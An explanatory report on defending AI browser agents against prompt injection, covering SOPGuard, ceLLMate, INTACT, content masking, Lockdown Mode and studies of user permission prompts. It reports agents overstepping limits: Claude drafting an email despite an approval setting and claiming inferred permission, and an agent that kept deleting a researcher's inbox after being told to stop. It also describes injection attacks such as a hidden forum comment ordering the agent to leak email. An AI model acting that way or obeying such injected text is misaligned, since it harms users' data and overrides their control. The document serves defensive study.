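A simpler system would label everything the agent writes with every origin in the conversation. It wouldn't rely on a model's judgment, but after one visit to a bank, it would ask for approval whenever the agent wrote a comment on another site. Trail of Bits' proposed policy would be stricter, because it would block the request instead of asking.

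SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to 0.00 on SOPBench, the test set in which BrowserOS had often leaked private data. This included the frame test, in which BrowserOS had leaked data every time, even without an attacker. But Wang and colleagues count any transfer the user approves as authorized. The result therefore shows that SOPGuard stopped to ask the user in these tests, but it doesn't show how often a real user would give the right answer.

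SOPGuard increased running times by 2.07% to 5.79%. At the low end, the average task took 135.1 seconds instead of 132.4. The extra calls to the model also cost money. On three standard benchmarks of web tasks, average scores with and without SOPGuard differed by at most 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Five runs per setting are too few to rule out a small loss, but the averages make a large one unlikely. The agent also completed all 100 harmless tasks that involved pages from different origins. These tests did not measure how often a person would be interrupted in a normal day of browsing.

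SOPGuard has the most difficulty with paraphrased text. If the agent copies a prescription number, the database should contain a match. If it writes that the user "takes something for blood pressure", there may be no match, and the label then depends on which sources the model lists for the text.

The score is the number of labels that both the model and human annotators assigned, divided by the number that either assigned. If the right labels were the pharmacy and the bank and the model named only the bank, the score would be one half. With data from two to ten origins, GPT-5.4 and o3 averaged at least 0.955. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did worse, so SOPGuard may be less reliable with cheaper models.

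Some labeling mistakes are harmless. In the last example, SOPGuard would still stop the agent from writing the text into a survey, because the bank's label also differs from the survey's. SOPGuard fails to block a leak when the model labels private text as coming only from the page that is about to receive it.

An attacker can try to cause that mistake. Wang and colleagues wrote injections that told the agent both to leak data and to treat the destination page as the only source. Across 100 test cases, hand-written injections hardly raised the leak rate, and those refined by automated rehearsal raised it slightly after many more attempts. The attacker has to mislead the model twice with the same text, and the second deception is useless if the database already has a match. Wang and colleagues accept that someone may find a stronger attack.

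The write tools they describe fill in fields and type text. An agent can also send data out by opening an address that contains the data. Chrome's check on made-up addresses is meant to prevent this.

### Rules supplied by websites

Security rules about clicks are difficult to write because a click at the same position might open an email or delete it. Blocking particular commands does not work well either. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that was blocked from going directly to a website but reached it by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

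ceLLMate therefore checks HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website. The request to add a login key to a GitLab account, for example, goes to a particular address however the agent reached the button. Each website would publish an agent sitemap that lists such requests and gives each a plain name, such as "PlaceOrder". The site or another trusted party would also write policies that allow, deny or set conditions on those actions.

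Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a coffee maker on Amazon for no more than $50. A model reads the task and the available policies, but no web pages, then selects the smallest set of permissions the task needs and fills in the $50 limit. The user reviews the permissions, and after that only the user can change them. A browser extension then checks each request against them. It can also count orders, since an agent could otherwise get around the limit by placing two orders for $49.

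The researchers tested how well three models selected policies for 209 shopping, travel and software-development tasks. Each model chose exactly the right set for at least 94% of the tasks in each category. The models were less reliable when they also had to fill in values, getting 81% to 97% of 32 shopping tasks right. One model took a request to put a sofa under $300 on a wishlist as permission to add the sofa to the shopping cart. A user who checks the permissions may notice such an error.

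Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate's blocking by assuming that the attacker already controlled the agent, so the result does not depend on how well a model resists injected text. They wrote 12 scripts that directly carried out attacks on GitLab, such as stealing access tokens or deleting projects, while the user's task was only to comment on an issue or upvote it. ceLLMate blocked all 12, but every attack required an action that the policy prohibited. The same benchmark has attacks on Reddit in which the agent posts phishing or harassment. The researchers left those out because commenting was a legitimate part of the task.

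The checks slowed a series of 11 page visits by 7.25% with a sitemap of 100 entries and by 15% with 300. Getting the sitemaps may be a bigger problem than the delay. The researchers made one by hand for 51 GitLab functions, and a site would have to update its own whenever relevant requests changed. Meng and colleagues expect sites to maintain sitemaps to protect their users. *What It Is, Not What It Says* considers this less likely, because websites have been slow to adopt even established security measures.

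ceLLMate adds no protection for actions that a sitemap omits. The prototype assumes that no other extension interferes with requests, which is risky given the extension attacks on Claude, Comet and Edge. It also does not check WebSocket connections, which many sites use for live updates.

### The forum thread under SOPGuard and ceLLMate

In the forum example, a hidden comment contains an instruction for the agent to post the user's latest email as a reply. SOPGuard doesn't restrict reading, so the agent could open the webmail and read the email, which would be labeled mail.example. When the agent tried to paste the email into the reply box, SOPGuard would prompt the user to approve or refuse writing data from mail.example into forum.example. A user who wanted only a summary would have good reason to refuse, but if they approved, the attacker would get the email.

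ceLLMate would apply its limits before the agent read the thread. From the request to summarize a thread at forum.example, the model should select only permission to read threads there. ceLLMate would then block the request for the inbox, since it refuses sites outside the task by default. It would also block the reply, provided that the forum's sitemap distinguished reading from posting. The user would not have to recognize the attack while it was happening.

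The comparison changes if the user also wants the agent to email the summary to a colleague. SOPGuard would interrupt this legitimate task because it moves text from the forum to the mail site, even though the thread is public. ceLLMate would need to permit sending mail. With well-chosen permissions, the agent still could not open existing messages, so the attacker could not get the latest email, but the attacker might still make the agent send the colleague a false summary.

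### Limits inside a page

SOPGuard and Chrome's lists treat everything from one origin alike, but a single page can contain content from many parties. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (October 2026) proposes limits on individual page elements. A browser already gives each element only certain abilities. A link can open a page and a form can send data, while a plain heading can do neither. But an agent that reads the whole page at once can follow an instruction in a heading and click a button elsewhere.

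INTACT, a proposed system, records which party's code created or changed each element of a web page. It then shows the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a log of earlier steps, but not the text of other elements. Ordinary software carries out the model's decision only if that element supports the action, and asks the user before acting on any element from a third party, such as an advertiser.

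In a crawl of 1,270 home pages, a browser's usual records of origin missed 58.7% of third-party elements. When a site loads an advertiser's script and the script adds a button to the page, the browser treats the button as the site's own. Chrome's agent would therefore trust the button, although it can hide an unrelated advertising frame.

For the attack test, the researcher instructed the model to obey injected text, then had it plan tasks on 1,091 of the pages. A conventional planner that read the whole page followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got past the planner, and these would have reached the user only as requests for consent. Most of these involved a fake "Continue" button or another element the attacker had added. In 546 attacks designed to make the agent copy information from the page into the attacker's own field, INTACT never copied it. On harmless versions of the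 tasks, 979 of the 1,091 plans needed no consent.

Isolation on this scale makes planning much slower and more expensive. The median planning time was 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner, and the median cost rose from $0.0021 to $0.0045. Running more model calls in parallel might reduce the time to about 12.5 seconds, but that version has not been built. An AI judge found that isolation lost functionality on 3.7% of tasks, but it examined plans that had not been carried out, so the true loss may differ. INTACT also can't compare values in different elements while planning, which is a serious limit for tasks such as finding the cheapest flight.

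INTACT would give only partial protection in the forum example. It treats whatever the site's own server sends as trusted, and a forum's server normally sends users' comments, so the comment would count as the forum's own content. Reading the comment in isolation would keep it from directing clicks on other elements, but the tests covered one page at a time and did not include requests for summaries.

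*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replaces untrusted text with a placeholder, such as "user comment", before the agent reads the page. If the agent needs information from a comment, it sends a question to a separate model and specifies whether the answer should be yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer, but can't use these formats to pass the agent a new instruction.

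With masking, the agents completed about as many of the 100 tasks on ten purpose-built websites as they did without it. Costs were 1.05 to 1.84 times as high, although about 15% of tasks became cheaper because the agent had less clutter to read. In a separate test, none of the strengthened injection attacks worked.

The guarantee depends on marking every untrusted part of the page correctly. The researchers marked GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand with only 15 to 30 rules per site, and a model can create the marks if the site doesn't. But *What It Is, Not What It Says* reports that one mislabeled element raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%. Masking also limits what the agent can do. It can count the comments in a thread from the placeholders, but a proper summary requires free text. Nikolić and colleagues tested a version that returns such text if the user approves it first,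 so a person again has to notice the attack.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode prevents data theft by closing exfiltration paths, but makes ChatGPT much less useful. OpenAI introduced it in February 2026 as an option for executives, security teams and others at high risk (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*), and extended it to personal accounts in June.

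With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT can browse only cached pages, which are copies OpenAI already holds. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker can't receive stolen text through a web address. ChatGPT also can't download files or run deep research, and according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, agent mode is off as well. This comes closer to removing a browser agent than limiting it, since tasks such as booking an appointment require live pages.

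In OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, a cached forum thread can still contain a hidden comment that distorts the summary. Memory and uploaded files also remain available, so the conversation may contain private data, although there are fewer ways for it to leak. OpenAI does not guarantee that theft is impossible, and names connected apps as a remaining risk. In company accounts, administrators choose which apps stay available. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write anything that an attacker might be able to see.

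Users can turn the mode off for a single chat. They may also think it covers more than it does, because it doesn't affect network access in Codex, the coding tool whose Chrome extension works in the user's own profile. Neither of OpenAI's two pages includes test results.

### Fixed rules and model-based checks

Most of these designs combine fixed rules with a model's judgment, and many of them also rely on the user:

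| Design | Fixed code | A model's judgment | The user's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Enforces the lists and restricts made-up addresses | Which origins are relevant, and whether an action fits the goal | Approves payments, messages and other sensitive steps |
| SOPGuard | Labels what the agent reads and compares labels before writing | Where new or reworded text came from | Approves transfers between origins |
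| ceLLMate | Blocks requests outside the policy | Which policies the task needs | Approves the policies at the start |
| INTACT | Records who made each element and what it can do | What to do with each element | Approves steps on third-party elements |
| Content masking | Hides marked text and enforces the type of answer | What the hidden text contains, and sometimes what to mark | Approves free-text answers |
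| Lockdown Mode | Blocks live browsing and agent mode | None for these blocks | Turns the mode on or off |

A fixed rule gives the same result however persuasive the attacker's text is, but it can be wrong from the start if a model supplied the wrong information. It therefore matters whether that model reads text an attacker could have written. ceLLMate's policy selector and Chrome's gating function don't receive text from web pages, so an attacker has no direct way to influence them. SOPGuard's model may read the attacker's text when it determines where data came from, which is why Wang and colleagues could attack that step.

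Recognizing hostile text is harder. Wang and colleagues ran five injection detectors on 100 hostile and 100 clean pages for each of the five destinations in SOPBench. One detector, WebSentinel, missed at most 1% of the hostile pages but flagged 6% to 44% of the clean ones. BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of the hostile pages. None of the five had low rates of both misses and false alarms.

False alarms can far outnumber real attacks when attacks are rare. In the October 2025 web crawl, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection. On similar pages, a detector that flagged 6% of clean pages would raise more than 7,000 false alarms for each real injection. An agent that stopped at each alarm would be unusable, so its maker would probably have to accept a detector that misses more attacks.

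A model can still catch problems that a fixed rule can't express. A rule can allow or prohibit sending mail, but it can't distinguish an out-of-office message from a resignation. The User Alignment Critic might be able to, if it received the text. It therefore makes sense to block unneeded sites and actions with fixed rules, and to have a model check what the agent does with the rest. The model's mistakes would then put fewer accounts at risk.

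### Harms inside a permitted site

The origin-based limits do little when the attacker's text and the user's private data are on the same site, as in Trail of Bits' Instagram test. Chrome's list would include Instagram because the user asked for a summary of a message there. If the agent sent the stolen messages through Instagram's chat, SOPGuard would find matching labels and raise no alarm.

Email is a more serious case because a mail site can send data to any address. Suppose a hostile email tells the agent to copy a private message into a new email and send it to the attacker. The agent would be copying text from mail.example into mail.example, so SOPGuard would allow the transfer without asking for confirmation, and the attacker would receive the message.

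ceLLMate can draw finer distinctions if the site supports them. A mail provider could let an agent read messages without sending or deleting any, which would prevent the theft by email. On a shopping site, a $50 limit caps the loss from a forged order, but the agent could still buy the attacker's $49 product instead of the one the user wanted. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ceLLMate can't prevent the misuse of an action that its policy permits.

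Tighter permissions can reduce these harms only as far as the task allows. An agent that answers email has to read messages from strangers and send replies, and an attacker needs only those two permissions to get it to send out a login code.

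## Permission requests, convenience and the choice of browser

An agent that answers email needs the same permissions an attacker would use, so the last safeguard is often a user who notices a harmful step and refuses it. But a user who wants to finish a task and has already approved dozens of harmless steps may miss a harmful one. The choice between a logged-in and an isolated browser therefore depends partly on how carefully users read an agent's requests and partly on how much of their work the agent can't do in an isolated browser.

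### When agents ask

Browser agents differ in when they ask for permission. OpenAI's browser extension asks before the agent uses a new site, and Anthropic's browsers ask before Claude first acts on one. Agents may also ask before a sign-in or a particular action, such as sending a message. In a supervised session, the user has to watch the agent work. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes such a "watch mode" for email and financial sites, and OpenAI later added this mode to Atlas. With blanket approval, such as the "Act without asking" setting in Claude in Chrome, the user agrees to everything in advance.

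Parker explains that a fixed rule makes Chrome ask the user before the agent opens any site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banking sites and sites with medical records. Chrome also asks before its password manager signs the agent in to a site.

The third confirmation covers purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions. Google promises only that the agent "will try to pause" before such an action, because recognizing one partly depends on a model. The agent then asks for approval or hands the step to the user. In Google's example, the agent puts T-shirts in a shopping cart and stops at the payment page, where the user sees a button labeled "Take over task". A log lists each step, and the user can stop the agent at any time.

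In the forum example, these confirmations would come late. The user is already signed in to webmail, so Chrome would not ask for permission to use its password manager. The list of sensitive sites would trigger a confirmation only if it included the webmail address. If it didn't, and Chrome's separate limits on origins also failed, the agent could read the email before the user saw any request. The only remaining confirmation would come before the agent posted the reply.

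An agent doesn't necessarily ask for permission more often when it uses an isolated browser. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, or to approve or deny the agent's actions there. The agent opened Gmail in that browser without the permission ChatGPT needed elsewhere. In the Claude chatbot, they chose "Needs approval" for a connected email tool, but Claude still created a draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from their request.

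### Whether people read the requests

Researchers studied security warnings long before browser agents existed. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) removed the picture that a bank displayed to prove its site was genuine. Of 25 people using their own accounts, 23 typed their passwords anyway. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) found that 79% of people heeded phishing warnings that interrupted them, but only one participant heeded a warning that did not interrupt them. Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) found that 69% of 45 participants did not correctly use the prompts that Windows displays before a program changes the system.

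An agent's confirmation request has the advantage of interrupting the user. But an agent can ask many times in one task, while most people rarely see a phishing warning.

The largest set of recent figures comes from coding. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading them. Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test. It gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

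Auto Mode, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review to Auto Mode would have helped very little. Anthropic published these results to justify making Auto Mode the default. The testers had no real projects at risk, and they reviewed computer commands, which are harder to judge than a request to send an email.

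*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested permission requests closer to those of a browser agent. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven unrequested ones, to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money.

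The percentages below are the share of people who approved an unrequested action when the system asked them about it:

| Unrequested action | Asked about every action | Model screened first | User set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
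| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Far more people approved the call than the public post, so they were probably reading at least some of the descriptions, which were in plain language and named the data, recipient or amount. They still approved a large share of actions that nobody had requested.

The rules helped less than one might expect. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent acted. People who dislike an action can choose "never", so those who still get asked may be more willing to approve. That can't explain the whole difference, because the group with rules also blocked fewer unrequested actions overall, even counting the automatic blocks. Yan recruited extra participants only for that group, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

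The earlier loss calculation used an invented rate, with half of harmful steps getting past the confirmations, and gave an expected account loss of $50 over 1,000 tasks with ten signed-in services. The loss would be $86.40 if users let through 86.4% of harmful steps, like Anthropic's testers, and $40.30 if they let through 40.3%, like the people in Yan's study who decided on every action. Neither study used prompt injection in a real browser, but both suggest that confirmations reduce the loss much less than signing out of nine of the ten services.

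### How frequent requests wear down each kind of permission

Repetition weakens each kind of permission in a different way:

| Permission | What users tend to do when it comes up often | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Per site | Choose "always allow" | A chance to refuse when a later task doesn't need the site |
| Per action | Approve out of habit | Their check on the recipient, amount or content |
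| Per sign-in | Stay signed in, or stop questioning sign-in pages | A limit on later tasks, or a chance to notice a fake page |
| Supervised session | Look away, or stop using the agent | Their attention, or the time the agent was meant to save |
| Blanket approval | Turn it on to avoid the other requests | Every later decision |

Many people give agents blanket approval. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have clicked "don't ask again" for computer commands or used the mode that skips permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviews 290 incident reports about AI agents. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt displayed a command without making its effect clear. A browser agent's request can be just as uninformative if it names a button but not what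 the button does.

Supervision is also difficult because a person has to stay alert while almost nothing goes wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks, but they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page. Someone watching an agent write a forum reply might notice the stolen email in the text box but miss that the agent had opened the wrong site a minute earlier.

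The usual reply is that agents should ask less often and at better moments, and some evidence supports this. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan gives users something they have an opinion about, although some of those rejections are surely about the plan's quality and not its safety. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that people cared whether an action matched their intention and whether they could undo it. It recommends making important actions easier to review without constant interruptions.

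*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes a Chrome extension, PlowPilot, that asks the user only when a model predicts that they would want to step in. In a preliminary study, users rated it 36.8% higher on average than an earlier version that let them intervene at every step. These ratings measure satisfaction, though, and a user can be satisfied with an agent that has forwarded an email without telling them.

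Fewer requests also did not make people more careful in Yan's study. The group whose model screened actions before asking for permission saw 10 requests instead of 18, yet approved slightly more of the actions they had not asked for. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause the fatigue that Anthropic measured after 50. The case for asking less often is therefore stronger for long sessions.

Agent makers are moving toward having a model review the agent's actions. In October 2026, Anthropic said it would make Auto Mode the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Michael and Roesner object that commercial agents often leave users to choose between constant permission requests and an automatic reviewer that they can't inspect or control.

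### What isolation costs

The most obvious drawback of an isolated browser is that the agent can't do anything behind a login until the user signs in. Sites often treat a new browser as an unknown device and ask for a code from the user's phone, so the user has to be present when the agent reaches the login page. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* recommends clearing the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions, so the user has to repeat these steps next time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* makes a similar point about its coding agent, calling confinement safe but "high-maintenance" because each new ability needs configuring.

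Some sites block browsers they don't recognize, even from public pages. If OpenAI's cloud browser encounters a CAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from software, it may stop and return the page to the user. According to OpenAI, sites hosted by Vercel recognize the browser's signed requests automatically, but the owners of some other sites have to adjust their firewall. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) notes that Amazon and other popular sites intermittently show CAPTCHAs or refuse access when they detect possible automation.

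A fresh browser also loses personalization. A shop that doesn't recognize the user can't show their saved address, member prices or last order, and search results may suit them less well. This helps slightly when comparing prices, because the agent sees what any new customer would see.

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available measure of these drawbacks. It tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, such as ordering food and applying for jobs, on 144 live websites. Each run started with a fresh browser profile, and software blocked the final request to prevent real orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best but completed only 33.3% of the tasks. Much stronger models have come out since, so the reasons for failure are now more useful than the score.

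The researchers examined 26 of Sonnet's failures. Anti-bot systems blocked the agent in eight, and it got stuck at a login or sign-up page in five. In seven others, it completed nearly the whole task but never pressed the final button, a failure unrelated to isolation. If those 26 were typical of all 102 failures, about 20 tasks failed at a login or sign-up page. Saved logins could then have raised the success rate from 33% to at most about 46%, assuming nothing else went wrong in those tasks.

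That estimate may be too low for ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that required a code sent to a phone. It is also unclear how many of the eight anti-bot failures a logged-in browser would have avoided. People completed all 153 tasks in the same recording setup, so the sites were probably reacting to the agent's behavior as well as to the new profile. The agent would behave the same way in the user's own browser.

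Most other completion rates can't be used to measure how much missing logins hurt an agent's performance, because the tasks don't require logging in. *WebHarbor* (2026) points out that all 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a popular test on live sites, work without a login. Another test, WebArena, starts the agent already signed in. The two tests also use different sites and tasks, so the difference between their scores would not isolate the effect of logins.

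Blocking on public pages seems to be concentrated on a few sites. *Back to Basics* (2026) removed nine sites, which accounted for 20 of the 300 tasks, from Online-Mind2Web because they blocked the test network. On the remaining sites, the agent reported a block in only 5 of 560 runs, all on the same apartment-listing site.

### Setups in between

A user doesn't have to choose between an empty browser and one with every account. The main alternatives are these:

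| Setup | What a misled agent can reach | Extra work for the user | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate profile for the agent | Only the accounts added to that profile | Sign in once per account | Accounts pile up until it resembles the everyday profile |
| Dedicated account with few privileges | What that account owns or can see | Create the account and share items with it | The task needs the user's main account after all |
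| One sign-in for one task | One account, until the session ends | Sign in and out every time | The user forgets to sign out |

In the loss calculation, a separate profile lowers R for every account left out of the profile. A dedicated account can also lower L. For example, a second shop account with a prepaid card limits a forged order to the card's balance, and a second calendar account can hold only the events the user shares with it. A dedicated account doesn't work for a mailbox full of old messages, because the agent needs those messages.

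Signing in for only one task leaves the least exposed afterwards. OpenAI recommended a version of this for Atlas in December 2025, advising users who could not stay logged out to limit the agent to the sites the task required. Users can easily stay signed in after a task, however, because Anthropic's built-in browser and OpenAI's cloud browser keep logins for later tasks. Nolan (2025), in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*, quotes George Chalhoub of University College London, who doubts that users realize how much they share when they import passwords and history from an old browser.

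In the Windows study by Motiee and colleagues, all 45 participants used an administrator account even though Windows offered accounts with fewer privileges, and 91% did not know the benefits of those accounts. Few people are likely to set up a second account for their agent unless the product does it for them, as Brave does by creating a separate profile automatically.

### Conflicting advice

When Atlas launched in October 2025, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended logged-out mode for any task that didn't need the user's accounts. He considered logged-in mode suitable for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. In his view, asking the agent to add ingredients to a shopping cart was generally safer than asking it to review emails and "take whatever actions are needed".

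Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, called logged-out mode "very smart" and said he often lets coding agents use a browser without his sessions. He objected to logged-in mode because it unfairly burdens users with security decisions. He also tried Stuckey's other safeguard, a watch mode that should pause the agent if the user leaves a sensitive page. On GitHub and a banking site, Atlas kept working after he switched to another application. This was one informal test just after launch, but it shows why users shouldn't assume that watch mode is working.

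The two agree about tasks that need no account but disagree about whether a user can tell which logged-in tasks are safe. Later attacks support Willison's view. In Zenity's demonstrations, the malicious text reached agents through Gmail and X, which many people would trust.

In December 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner went further, telling security chiefs that they "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future" (quoted in Alger (2025), *Should Organizations Block AI Browsers?*). Gartner's reasons include prompt injection, passwords lost to phishing sites, expensive purchasing mistakes and employees who have the browser complete their security training, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. The University of Washington researchers gave individuals similar advice.

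Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls the ban futile because employees already use these products everywhere. That is a fair warning about enforcement, but it doesn't show that the risks are acceptable. A better objection is that banning all AI browsers is too broad, because most of Gartner's examples require an employee's login or a way to pay, and an agent in an empty browser has neither. A company could allow agents in an empty browser and block them in employees' everyday profiles, provided it also stopped people from signing in to work accounts in the empty browser.

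Anthropic offers both kinds of browser and strongly advises against using either for financial accounts, medical information or other people's personal data. Taken literally, this advice rules out using them with most people's email, because most inboxes contain some of that information.

### Comparing prices, filling a basket and sorting email

A user who wants to compare the price of a kettle at five shops doesn't need to log in, so an isolated browser with no saved sessions is the better choice. Approving each shop separately adds little protection because the browser has no accounts to protect, and blanket approval is reasonable if the agent also has no access to connected apps or private files. If a shop blocks the agent, the user can look up that price in a minute. The agent could still report a false price, but the user will see the real one before paying.

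Many online shops let visitors fill a basket without an account. The agent can do this in an isolated browser, and the user can then take over, enter an address and pay. To repeat a previous order, the agent needs access to the user's shop account, but not to their email or bank account. In either case, only the final decision to place the order is worth the user's full attention.

OpenAI tells users of its cloud browser to check the website, the intended recipient, the items, the price and any changes to the account before they confirm. The recipient needs particular care because Zenity made Atlas change the delivery address on Amazon. The same check also catches mistakes that no attacker caused. Four of the 26 failures that Zhang and colleagues examined involved the wrong version of a product, such as one box of 20 chicken nuggets instead of two boxes of ten. Some shops may not let the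 agent reach the confirmation step, and TechRadar's *I tried to get ChatGPT Agent (and Gemini) to shop on Amazon* describes both agents failing on Amazon.

An agent that sorts email needs access to the mailbox, whichever browser it uses. If the user signs in only to email, the agent can't reach the bank's session, but it can still read login codes that arrive by email. OpenAI warns against broad requests such as "Check my email and handle everything". A narrower request, such as moving newsletters into a folder, makes it harder for an injected instruction to pass as part of the task.

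Asking the user to approve each of 200 message moves would be a poor safeguard, because most of the requests would come after the point where Anthropic's testers were refusing only about 5% of dangerous commands. The agent could instead show a single list of proposed moves, which would be easier to check, and ask separately before sending or deleting anything. Moving messages is also safer than deleting them because the user can undo a move.

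The product has to enforce these limits, because writing them into the request is not enough. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and continued after the researcher told it to stop.
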